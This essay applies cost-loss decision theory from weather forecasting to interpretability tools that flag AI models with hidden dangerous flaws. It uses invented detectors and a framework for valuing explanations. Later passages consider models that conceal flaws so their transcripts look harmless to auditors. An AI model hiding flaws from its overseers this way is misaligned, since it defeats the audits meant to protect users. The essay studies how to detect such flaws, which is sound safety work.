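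Real forecasts can be useful to only a narrow group of users. Richardson plots the value curve for ECMWF's single-run forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. The few studies that had estimated ratios for real businesses found low ones: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All of these are below the range in which the rain forecasts had value. This shows how a skilful forecast can fail to help most of its likely users, though it doesn't prove that forecasts are useless to raisin growers, who care about a different event with a different base rate.

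### Tool A

In a release decision, the event is that an AI model has a dangerous hidden flaw, and protection means holding the model back. C is the cost of the delay to the developer and the people who would have used the model. L is the harm a flawed model would do if released.

Nobody appears to have published a value curve for an interpretability tool, so this example uses an invented one, Tool A. It flags 80% of flawed models (H = 0.80) and 10% of harmless ones (F = 0.10), and 5% of the models it examines are flawed (o = 0.05). Of 1,000 models, Tool A flags 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged model is therefore flawed with probability 40/135, or 0.296, and an unflagged model with probability 10/865, or 0.012. By the condition above, Tool A can help only developers whose α lies between 0.012 and 0.296.

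The table gives the total expense of each policy for the 1,000 models, in units of the cost of holding back one model. In the last column, the developer ignores Tool A whenever doing so lowers the total expense.

| α | Loss per flawed release | Hold all | Release all | Obey Tool A | Perfect tool | V if obeyed | V if used sensibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,135 | 50 | −1.19 | 0 |
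| 0.02 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 635 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 185 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 125 | 160 | 50 | −0.47 | 0 |

Tool A is the same in every row, but how it benefits a developer depends on α. A developer with α = 0.02 would hold back every model by default, so the benefit comes from releasing the 865 models that Tool A does not flag. Releasing them saves 865, but the 10 flawed models among them cause losses of 500. A developer with α = 0.20 would release every model by default, so the benefit comes from the flags. They prevent 40 flawed releases, which would each cause a loss of 5, but the developer has to hold back 135 models.

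When α is 0.005, releasing a flawed model does 200 times as much damage as holding a model back. Releasing the 865 unflagged models still avoids 865 holds, but the 10 flawed ones among them now do as much damage as 2,000 holds. A developer who followed Tool A would do much worse than one who ignored it and held every model back. A reading of "no flaw found" lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 1.2%, but this developer should release a model only if that probability is below 0.5%. Tool A therefore has no value to this developer, who should hold the model back whatever it reports.

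Tool A would become useful to this developer if its hit rate rose above about 91% while its false alarm rate stayed the same. It would also become useful without any improvement if other tests had already lowered the probability of a flaw from 5% to below about 2.2%, because Tool A's reading would then be enough to bring the probability under 0.5%. A tool's value therefore depends partly on what the developer already knows.

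A developer with α = 0.40 should instead release every model, because even after an alarm the chance of a flaw is only 30%.

### Obeying a signal and using it well

A negative V means that the policy for using a tool is bad, though the tool itself may still be useful. Palmer and Richardson recommend ignoring the signal and relying on the base rate whenever V is below 0. Because this option is always available in the model, a free signal, used optimally, never has negative value. If a rule requires a developer to act on the tool's output, the developer loses that option and the signal's value can fall below zero.

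If the tool reports a score or a probability, the user can often do better by moving the threshold than by ignoring the tool. Each threshold has its own H and F, and so its own value curve. In Richardson's example, which uses ECMWF's temperature forecasts six days ahead, a user with a ratio of 0.1 gets 40% of the value of perfect forecasts by acting whenever the ensemble gives a probability of 10% or more, but gets no value by waiting for a probability above 50%.

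Drawing the curves for all thresholds on one graph and keeping only the highest point at each α gives an upper envelope. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports value this way and states that the result is the maximum potential value, not what users would get from a threshold chosen in advance. The envelope assumes that each user knows their own α and has picked the best threshold for it. If researchers choose the thresholds using the same cases on which they measure value, some of the apparent value may be luck.

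Ensembles do well in these comparisons largely because users can choose their own threshold. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares one detailed run of a weather model with an ensemble of 14 coarser runs that needed about the same computing power. One day ahead, most users did better with the ensemble, except those with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. From three days ahead, all users did. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result after converting an AI weather model from single forecasts to an ensemble. Ten days ahead, the value curve for unusually high or low readings peaked at 0.07 for the original model and 0.32 for the ensemble. Some of that gain must come from better forecasts, because averaging the ensemble's members also reduced the errors.

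Interpretability tools that produce scores give decision-makers the same freedom to choose a threshold, as long as they can see the scores. Anthropic's 99th-percentile cut-off for flagging transcripts fixed one pair of H and F. A cautious reader who would have preferred the 95th percentile can't apply that cut-off with only a list of flagged transcripts.

### What the model assumes

The formula for V rests on five assumptions, some easier to relax than others: there are only two actions, the user knows C and L, protection prevents the whole loss, the decision comes up many times, and the user cares only about the average expense.

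Adding a third action can eliminate the value of the forecasts. Suppose the builder can also buy a $30 tarpaulin that reduces the loss on a rainy day from $500 to $100. Using one every day costs $10,950 for the tarpaulins and $10,500 for damage on the 105 rainy days, or $21,450 in total. That is less than the $23,500 the builder spent by following the forecasts without tarpaulins. The tarpaulin is the cheapest choice whichever forecast the builder receives, so the forecasts no longer affect what the builder does, and their value falls from 0.5 to zero. Carter handles larger sets of options with a table of expenses for every combination of action and outcome, from which the user picks the action with the lowest expected expense. The method works, but a single cost-loss ratio no longer describes the user. This limitation applies to developers who can restrict or retrain a model, because they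 have more than two options.

The builder can use the curve without knowing C and L exactly, because it shows V for every ratio α. A builder who is confident that α is between 0.09 and 0.68 knows that the forecasts are worth following. Uncertainty matters more when the plausible range for α includes a point where the curve crosses zero.

Richardson shows that the formula still works when protection is only partial, provided α is replaced by the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If the builder's $100 cover lets through a fifth of the damage, it prevents $400 of loss instead of $500, and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Holding back a model might also give only partial protection if the developer keeps using it internally.

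The last two assumptions are linked, because over 365 days the builder's good and bad luck largely even out, so it makes sense to minimise the average. Someone who faces the choice once, or who could not survive the loss, may sensibly pay more than the average justifies. Carter describes an operator with little capital who protects more often than the long-run rule requires, to avoid a ruinous run of losses. Richardson, who thinks that most users are probably averse to risk, replaces money with utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome is to the person concerned. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of paying for protection is set by the probability of loss at which the person would be indifferent between paying C and taking the chance. That probability replaces α in the formula.

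A builder with no savings might pay the $100 even when the chance of rain was only 10%. This builder should read the value curve at 0.10 instead of 0.20, which lowers V from 0.50 to 0.06. Being more afraid of the loss makes the forecasts almost worthless to the builder, because it rains on 9% of the days with a forecast of no rain, just under the new 10% threshold.

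## Why a more accurate signal can be worth less

The same rain forecasts were worth a good deal to the builder and almost nothing to a builder with no savings. Two users can also disagree about which of two signals is better, even when one has the higher accuracy score. Improving a single accuracy score therefore does not guarantee that a signal becomes more valuable to a given user. Accuracy and value may still rise together most of the time. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, thought that making forecasts less accurate, by any reasonable measure, was unlikely to make them more valuable to most users.

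Their simplest counterexample is a forecaster who is always wrong. Anyone who noticed this could do the opposite of what the forecasts suggested and benefit as much as from perfect forecasts. They admit that this case is contrived and give a more ordinary one. Suppose a weather service judges its forecasts by the hit rate, H. It can raise H just by predicting the event more often. A user who suffers from false alarms then benefits less from the forecasts, even though H has risen.

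Doswell and Brooks, drawing on a 1987 paper by Murphy and Ehrendorfer, explain that no single number can completely describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no signal, because the signal can both miss events and raise false alarms. A given level of accuracy corresponds to a single level of value only under simplifying assumptions.

A more accurate tool can be worth less if it misses more flawed models. Tool A, the invented flaw detector from the last section, makes 105 errors on 1,000 models, of which 10 are misses and 95 are false alarms. Suppose another tool makes 30 misses and 75 false alarms. Both tools classify 89.5% of the models correctly. For a developer with α = 0.05, releasing one flawed model is as bad as holding back 20 models, so following Tool A is as bad as 335 holds and following the other tool is as bad as 695. If the other tool made 20 fewer false alarms, it would be more accurate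 than Tool A, but following it would still be as bad as 675 holds.

Constructed examples don't show how often this happens in practice. Doswell and Brooks also cite a 1996 study by Roebber and Bosart, subtitled "A real-world analysis", as showing a considerable difference between accuracy and value. More recent tests of AI weather models, described below, give more detail.

### Tool B

Tool B, also hypothetical, flags models less readily. It flags half of flawed models (H = 0.50) and 1% of harmless ones (F = 0.01). At the same base rate of 5%, every 1,000 models include 50 flawed and 950 harmless ones, and Tool B flags on average 25 of the flawed models and 9.5 of the harmless ones.

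Tool B is right about 96.6% of models, compared with 89.5% for Tool A. But percent correct is a poor measure for rare events. Murphy recounts how, in the 1880s, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were more than 95% correct. He would have scored even higher by never forecasting a tornado. Similarly, a tool that never flagged anything would be correct more often than Tool A.

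The Brier score is a more respectable measure. It applies to probabilities, and is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. To apply it to the two tools, we first turn each verdict into the probability that it implies. A flag from Tool A means a 0.296 chance of a flaw, and no flag means a 0.012 chance. Tool A's score over 1,000 models is then

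[40(1 − 0.296)² + 95(0.296)² + 10(1 − 0.012)² + 855(0.012)²] / 1,000 = 0.038

Tool B scores 0.031. Predicting the base rate of 5% for every model would score 0.0475, so both tools improve on the base rate, and Tool B improves on it more.

A developer who chose by either score would pick Tool B. If the developer uses each tool sensibly, the tools' values are as follows.

| α | Loss per flawed release, in holds | V of Tool A | V of Tool B |
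|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.37 |

At α = 0.02, Tool B is worth nothing because the developer should hold back every model with or without it. Releasing the 965.5 models that Tool B doesn't flag would avoid 965.5 holds, but the 25 flawed models among them would do as much damage as 1,250 holds. Tool A leaves only 10 flawed models unflagged, so the developer should still use its results to decide which models to release.

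At α = 0.20, the developer would release everything by default, with a loss equivalent to 250 holds. Tool A reduces this loss to 185, and Tool B reduces it to 159.5. Tool B misses more flawed models, but it leads the developer to hold back far fewer harmless ones.

The two value curves therefore cross. Tool A's curve peaks higher but is positive only for ratios between 0.012 and 0.296, while Tool B's is positive from 0.026 to 0.725. With Tool A, the developer avoids 15 more flawed releases than with Tool B but holds back 100.5 more models. Tool A is better only if 15L is greater than 100.5C, so the curves cross where α is 15/100.5, or 0.149. Developers who think a flawed release is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a delay should prefer Tool A, unless their α is so low that both tools are useless.

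Other accuracy scores favour Tool A, such as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.85 for Tool A and 0.745 for Tool B. For a tool that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC depends only on H − F, which is also the height of the value curve's peak. Percent correct, by contrast, counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, as a user with α = 0.5 would. Anyone who calls one of these tools "more accurate" is therefore assuming a particular kind of user, perhaps without realising it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) similarly lists accuracy among the measures for a fixed decision threshold and the Brier score among those for a range of thresholds.

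### What the Brier score averages

Murphy (1966) linked the Brier skill score to users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios, a result that takes only a few steps to derive. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives a modern version.

A user's excess expense is how much more they spend or lose than an oracle would, measured in units of L as before. If the user protects and the event doesn't happen, the user spends α and the oracle spends nothing, so the excess is α. If the user doesn't protect and the event happens, the user loses 1 and the oracle would have spent α, so the excess is 1 − α. In the other two cases, the excess is zero.

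Now give the same forecast, p, to a crowd of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with α below p protect, and the others don't. If nothing happens, the average excess is

∫₀ᵖ α dα = p²/2

If the event happens, it is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − α) dα = (1 − p)²/2

These are exactly half the squared errors in the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average excess expense of evenly spread users. The skill score is 0.20 for Tool A and 0.34 for Tool B, so these users together would get 20% of a perfect tool's savings with Tool A and 34% with Tool B.

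An even spread of cost-loss ratios is a strange assumption for most real decisions. It implies that half of all users would lose less than twice what protection costs, and only a tenth would lose more than ten times what it costs. Richardson cites Roebber and Bosart for the view that, on general economic grounds, low ratios are more likely than high ones.

If users of the two invented tools are spread evenly across cost-loss ratios, about three quarters of their gain in the range where Tool B is better goes to those with ratios above 0.30. These developers would release a model even after Tool A had flagged it, because they think a flawed release is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a delay. If the ratios are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so that every user's loss is at least ten times the cost of protection, Tool A delivers 61% of the savings from a perfect tool and Tool B 40%.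 If the developers who matter all face large losses, ranking the tools by Brier score would therefore favor the tool that is worse for most of them.

Weather centres face the same problem when they decide how to spend their computing power. In an idealised study that Richardson describes, ensembles of more than 30 to 50 runs offered little gain when judged by the Brier skill score. Richardson then repeated the calculation for an event that happens 1% of the time, with more weight on users with low ratios, and found potential benefits from ensembles of several hundred runs. A centre that looked only at the Brier score might choose an ensemble too small for the users with the most to lose.

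A forecast with a low Brier skill score can also have high value for some users. For five-day forecasts of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happens about 2% of the time, Richardson reports a score of only 0.06 for the European Centre's ensemble, but the value curve peaks at about 0.6. Almost all the value goes to users with low cost-loss ratios, who are a small share of users when ratios are evenly distributed.

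The ranking can also depend on the base rate. In medicine, Sjoberg and Vickers warned that the Brier score may rank diagnostic tests inappropriately as the prevalence of a disease varies. Likewise, if 20% of models were flawed instead of 5%, the invented Tool A would have the better Brier score, 0.091 against 0.096, although H and F would be unchanged for both tools. Since nobody knows how common hidden flaws are in AI models, a ranking by Brier score on test models might not hold for real ones.

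### When higher quality guarantees higher value

One signal is better than another for everybody if the worse signal is just a noisy version of the better one. The statistician David Blackwell made this precise in the early 1950s. Signal A is sufficient for signal B if someone who sees only A's readings could produce readings with the same statistical properties as B's by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. Adding noise in this way is called garbling. In symbols,

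P(b | x) = Σₐ g(b | a) P(a | x)

where x is the truth, a and b are the readings of the two signals, and g(b | a) is the probability of replacing reading a with reading b. The important condition is that g does not depend on x.

Sufficiency guarantees value because a person with A can garble its reading and then act as someone with B would, with the same results on average. There may be a better way to use A, but they never have to do worse. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if every possible decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their options and losses, then B must be a garbled version of A, so no weaker kind of superiority can give the same guarantee.

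Suppose Tool C is Tool A with half of its flags deleted at random. H falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and F from 0.10 to 0.05. Tool C is worth at most half as much as Tool A to any developer who benefits from Tool A. But its percent correct is higher, at 92.3% compared with 89.5%, because deleting flags removes more false alarms than hits. The Brier score correctly gets worse, rising from 0.038 to 0.043.

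In 1988, Ehrendorfer and Murphy applied sufficiency to weather forecasts. They showed that if one forecasting system is sufficient for another, its forecasts must also be more accurate on measures such as the mean squared error. But a lower mean squared error generally doesn't establish sufficiency unless the system's accuracy is above a fairly high critical value. Often neither system is sufficient for the other. Ehrendorfer and Murphy recommended comparing forecasting systems by their basic performance characteristics rather than by an overall score.

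When two yes-or-no tools look for the same flaw at the same base rate, one is sufficient for the other if and only if its flag raises the probability of a flaw at least as far and the absence of a flag lowers it at least as far. Tool B's flag raises the probability from 5% to 72%, while Tool A's raises it only to 30%. But when there is no flag, the probability falls to 1.2% with Tool A and only to 2.6% with Tool B. Neither tool is therefore sufficient for the other, and their value curves have to cross.

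A developer who sees the verdicts of two tools has at least as much information as either tool gives alone, and can always ignore one of them. Similarly, if a new version of a tool reports everything the old one did and more, nobody who uses it optimally will be worse off, apart from the cost of running it. But if the new version has a better average score and drops some of the old information, some users may be worse off.

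Sufficiency covers decisions with any number of options and outcomes, but accuracy scores become even less reliable guides to value when there are more than two outcomes. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) illustrates this with a fruit grower who has three ways of responding to three kinds of weather, including frosts and freezes. In such problems, the more accurate of two probability forecasts isn't necessarily the more valuable one. A release decision is closer to the fruit grower's problem than to the builder's if the developer has to distinguish between a harmless model, one that needs restrictions and one that needs retraining.

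### Murphy diagrams

When neither signal is sufficient for the other, comparing them across the whole range of users is better than comparing averages. Ehm and colleagues proposed a graph for this, called the Murphy diagram. For probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the horizontal axis is the cost-loss ratio, and the vertical axis is the average excess expense compared with an oracle. Each forecaster gets a curve, and lower is better. The area under the curve is half the Brier score.

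At α = 0.02, the height of the curve is 0.0117 for Tool A and 0.0190 for Tool B. At α = 0.20, the heights are 0.0270 and 0.0219, so the curves cross between these two values, at the same α as the value curves. A Murphy diagram gives much the same information as a plot of V, but it shows the expense in units of L instead of a share of the possible savings.

The diagram also shows whether the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Ehm and colleagues show that every scoring rule on which forecasters do best by stating their honest probabilities is a weighted average of the heights of this curve. The Brier score gives every cost-loss ratio the same weight, and other rules weight them differently. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well on every such rule. If the curves cross, choosing different weights can reverse the ranking.

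Ehm and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of forecasts, it is enough to compare the scores at a finite number of thresholds rather than at every point on the axis. For the two invented tools, the only thresholds that matter are the four probabilities that their verdicts imply. Tool A's curve is lower at 0.026 and Tool B's is lower at 0.296, so neither tool is better at every threshold.

With real data, each curve is only an estimate. When Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, they plotted the difference between the curves with 95% confidence bands. An apparent crossing could be due to chance if the bands include zero on one side of it.

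### Evidence from weather forecasting

A more accurate signal is often worth more. Doswell and Brooks describe a 1995 study by Leigh of an airline that used airport forecasts to decide whether its international flights to Sydney should carry extra fuel in case of a diversion. Leigh estimated that the forecasts were worth about 7 million Australian dollars a year to the airline, and that a further 1% of accuracy would add more than a million. But below a certain level of accuracy, the forecasts would have been worthless for this purpose. Most airlines carried the extra fuel whatever the forecast, so no improvement in accuracy could have had any value for them.

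*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) used AI weather models to study when power companies should send out repair crews before a storm. The further ahead the forecasts were made, the less valuable they were, with the peak of the value curve falling from 0.377 at one day ahead to 0.302 at five days. The peak was at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the base rate, as the theory requires.

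Comparisons between different kinds of weather model give less tidy results. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, with an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen. Each produced 50 forecasts at a time for the year 2021, up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather decisions that someone had already translated into costs, so they invented three tasks:

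- **Frost.** A farmer decides whether to protect crops that die below a certain temperature.
- **Heat.** A public authority decides whether to take measures against dangerous heat.
- **Wind power.** A supplier chooses from 11 options, which are to promise one of ten levels of output or to switch the turbines off. Delivering less than promised brings a penalty.

For the frost and heat tasks, the researchers varied the critical temperature and the relative costs of failing to protect and of protecting needlessly. They then measured the actual cost of the decisions and the cost gap, which is the difference between the cost the forecast implied and the actual cost.

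The two models had similar temperature forecast scores on the CRPS, a standard error score for probability forecasts. In the frost task, however, the AI model had the smaller cost gap for plants that die only at very low temperatures, and its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. In the heat task, it did better as the critical temperature rose, and better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The actual costs followed a similar pattern, though less clearly for heat.

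The clearest reversal came in the wind task. The AI model's day-ahead forecasts had a slightly worse CRPS but led to slightly lower actual costs. Forecasts at this range matter most because suppliers mostly trade power a day in advance.

Murphy's result would lead us to expect reversals much like these. According to Palmer and Richardson, the skill-score version of the CRPS is the Brier skill score averaged over every possible event threshold, such as every amount of rain. It therefore averages over events as well as over evenly spread users, and a farmer with one crop and one critical temperature is a tiny part of that average.

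The study has some weaknesses as evidence about value. The cost gap measures whether a user can anticipate costs, not whether the decisions are good. Switching off the turbines has a small fixed cost, so the cost gap is zero even on a windy day when the supplier could have sold power. The actual costs are better evidence, but they differed only slightly in the wind task. Raeth and Ludwig also checked the two models against different weather records, which might account for some of the smaller differences.

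AI weather models can also resemble Tool B. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) compares AIFS with the European Centre's physics-based model. AIFS forecast heavy rain (above 10 millimetres) less often than it occurred, but the heavy-rain forecasts it did make were more accurate than the physics-based model's. On the evidence so far, a town that floods easily might prefer the physics-based model, and a business for which precautions are expensive might prefer AIFS.

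In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) found this kind of split in some southern European cities. The physics-based model had the higher hit rate and was the better choice where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, while AIFS had the lower false alarm rate and was better where protection cost more. The data in their *Reproducibility package* are five-day temperature and wind forecasts for about a year from early 2024. That is a short record for extreme weather, so the result for any one city could easily change with more data.

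Value curves can also cross when one of the forecasts is an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* compares an ensemble with a single forecast. One day ahead, the ensemble was useful to a wider range of users. For unusually warm weather, it had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for the single forecast. From seven days ahead, the ensemble's value shifted towards users with low ratios, while the single forecast kept a little value for users with ratios above about 0.3.

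*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) compared a new AI model with two leading systems. For rain, wind speed and a measure of air pressure, the models provided little if any value to users with ratios below 0.01, who face the very largest losses. A better average score would not necessarily help these users, because they need forecasts that tell them when they can safely go without protection.

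Meteorologists are changing which losses they count when they value a forecast. *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026), presented at the European Geosciences Union meeting, extends relative economic value with two kinds of penalty. One covers losses that compound when a forecaster misses several events in a row, and the other covers the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. The value of a forecast depended on which penalties were included. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) extends the cost-loss model from average losses to extreme total losses.

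A modest penalty for compounding harm can change which signal is better. With α = 0.20, a missed flaw is as bad as 5 holds, and following Tool B gives a lower total loss than following Tool A, at 159.5 holds against 185. If compounding harm raised the average loss from a missed flaw to 7 holds, Tool A would have the slightly lower total, at 205 against 209.5.

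## What an explanation could add to a decision and what it does add

The imaginary developers who used Tools A and B knew exactly how reliable each tool was and always chose the action with the lowest expected loss, so their savings are the most the tools could add to the decision. A tool adds less when a real decision-maker misreads its output or already knows most of what it reports. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define what an explanation could add and what it does add separately, and apply both definitions to two studies with human participants and to a simulated audit of language models.

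Researchers more often judge explanations by their faithfulness or by whether people say they are clear. But a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions of people working with an AI system.

### The decision task and the ideal agent

A decision task has four parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a utility for each combination of action and state, and a prior (the probability of each state before the decision-maker sees any evidence). In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a physician decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores ε, a number between 0 and 1. The physician should order the biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε, so ε is the threshold, as the cost-loss ratio was for the builder.

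The physician may have three kinds of evidence. The features, X, are facts about the case, such as a chest X-ray. The prediction, Ŷ, is an AI model's estimate of the risk. The explanation, Z, might be a map of the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to that estimate.

The benchmark is an ideal Bayesian agent, who knows how often each piece of evidence accompanies each state, works out the probability of each state, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. With a signal Q, this agent scores on average

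R_Q = E_q[ max_a E( u(a, s) | q ) ]

where q is a reading of the signal, a is an action, s is the true state and u is the utility. An agent who knows only the prior has to take the same action every time, and scores

R_∅ = max_a E( u(a, s) )

The value of the signal is R_Q − R_∅. The builder with the year of rain forecasts saves $13,000 over 365 days, so the signal is worth about $36 a day. V is the signal's value divided by the value of a perfect signal.

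### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the features:

theoretic value = R_X − R_∅

The explanation does not appear in this formula because Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation can at most help someone extract what the features already contain. The theoretic value therefore describes the task. In the biopsy example, with ε = 0.5 and real hospital records, the value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of what the agent scored from the prior alone. If it had been close to zero, even the best explanation could have improved decisions by almost nothing, and the researchers would have learned nothing about the explanation from a disappointing result.

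They also split the theoretic value into the part that the explanation carries by itself, R_Z − R_∅, and the rest, R_X − R_Z. For the biopsy, they compared LIME and SHAP, which score the importance of parts of the input, with two methods that show a similar patient. The similar patients carried more information about the disease than the importance scores did, but all four explanations carried much less than the features. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

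The human-complementary value leaves out what people already know:

human-complementary value = R_{H ∪ X} − R_H

Here H stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. The ideal agent sees those decisions first, then the features. In a house-price example, learning a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already had a human estimate of the price, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points. The "human" estimates came from a simple formula, so the figures illustrate the method but aren't evidence about estate agents.

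*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the value of an AI signal alone and its value when combined with what the human knows. Progress on a fixed benchmark is evidence that the signal alone has become more valuable. A person using the AI for assistance usually cares about the combined value, which may not have changed much.

The behavioural value is the effect on real decisions:

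behavioural value = B_with − B_without

where B is the average utility that people achieve with or without the explanation, ideally in a randomised experiment. It can be negative. It is zero if people ignore the explanation, which may be common. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which draws on a survey of practitioners, concludes that explanations, including those from sparse autoencoders, "rarely influence real-world workflows".

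A hypothetical audit of 100 models, half of which have a flaw, shows how the three values relate. Utility is the share of correct verdicts. Guessing from the prior gives 50 correct verdicts, and an ideal reader of the models' transcripts would give 90, so the theoretic value is 0.40. Human auditors reading the same transcripts get 80 right, and an ideal agent who saw only their verdicts could do no better. The transcripts could therefore still add 0.10, which is the human-complementary value. With an interpretability tool, the auditors get 84 right, so the behavioural value is 0.04. That is a tenth of the theoretic value but two fifths of the human-complementary value.

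The human-complementary value can be misleading when people use their own knowledge badly. An auditor who was always wrong would, like the always-wrong forecaster, give an ideal agent perfect information. The human-complementary value of an explanation would then be zero, even if the explanation corrected the auditor and so was extremely useful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the related point that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people start out worse than someone who knows only the prior.

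### Proposition 1

Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an explanation cannot help the ideal agent at all. The result, their Proposition 1, rests on four premises:

1. The explanation depends only on the features and the prediction.
2. The agent already has the features and the prediction.
3. The agent knows how the features, predictions and explanations relate to the true state.
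4. The agent can work out every consequence of this knowledge, without error and at no cost.

It follows that

R_{X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z} = R_{X ∪ Ŷ}

An agent who knows the features and the prediction can work out the explanation from them, so reading it changes neither the probability of each state nor the best action. Guo and colleagues reach this conclusion through Blackwell's theorem, since an explanation of this kind is a garbling of the features and the prediction.

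The same argument implies that the AI model's prediction is also worthless to an agent that has all the model's inputs, because the agent can already do at least as well from those inputs. Yet few people would doubt that radiologists can benefit from a good AI model that reads X-rays. The result shows how far the ideal agent is from any real person, and Guo and colleagues draw the same lesson about explanations. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman stresses that explanations can still help imperfect people extract information they would otherwise miss.

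Guo and colleagues describe three ways agents can fall short of the ideal. Misinformed agents in effect see a blurred version of the features, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to read than the features. Misoptimising agents know the right probabilities but sometimes pick the wrong action, and an explanation may help them judge whether to trust the AI's prediction. Uninformed agents don't know how the evidence relates to the truth, so an explanation can help them only if it gives direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

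Auditors of AI models can easily be uninformed in this sense. If an auditor sees that a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" is active but does not know how often it is active in harmless models, they cannot tell whether the model is more likely to be dangerous. A calibrated probability that the model is dangerous would help them more than a longer list of features.

### Whether the premises hold in an audit

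The uncertain state in the biopsy example is a fact about the patient, but in an audit it is a fact about the AI model itself, such as whether it has a hidden flaw. An outside auditor who has only the model's inputs and outputs lacks the information in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two models can produce the same reply to the same prompt with different activations. An explanation computed from those activations then depends on more than the prompt and the reply, so the proof no longer applies.

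Suppose, as an extreme case, that flawed and harmless models write identical transcripts throughout an audit, so the transcripts have a theoretic value of zero. If the hypothetical Tool A reads activations and performs as well as before, a developer with α = 0.05 still gets 70% of the savings a perfect tool would provide. The earlier experiment on hints in multiple-choice questions had a similar result. The transcript did not establish what caused the answer, but a simple probe found the cause in the activations.

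Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that an explanation can at best help someone extract what is already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. She adds that an explanation is a function of the model, so it can't contain more information than the model does. These two limits differ when an auditor can't see inside the model. Inputs and outputs don't contain enough information to reveal a flaw that the model hides, which is a large part of why developers want to look inside.

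A developer's own safety team has the model's weights. If the weights count as part of X, Proposition 1 applies again, and an ideal team would gain nothing from a probe or an autoencoder, because it could work out directly from the weights how the model would behave in every situation. A real team has limited time and computing power, so the fourth premise fails.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain this limit theoretically in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In classical information theory, processing data by a fixed rule can't add information to it, but they show that it can add usable information for an observer with limited computing power. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the whole grid, while a limited one does better by learning to recognise the objects that emerge and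 how they move.

Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would still find it useful to be told what they are. An interpretability tool can help a safety team in the same way, by doing work that the team could have done in principle. Its value then depends on how much time the team has and how long the same discovery would take by other means. Guo and colleagues' three formulas don't account for time, so someone comparing tools would have to include it in the utility.

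### Real and random heatmaps

The first set of human decisions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed came from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Paid online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Half the dataset was genuine reviews from a travel website, and other workers had invented the rest. Each group of 80 participants received a different kind of help from a simple AI classifier.

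| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
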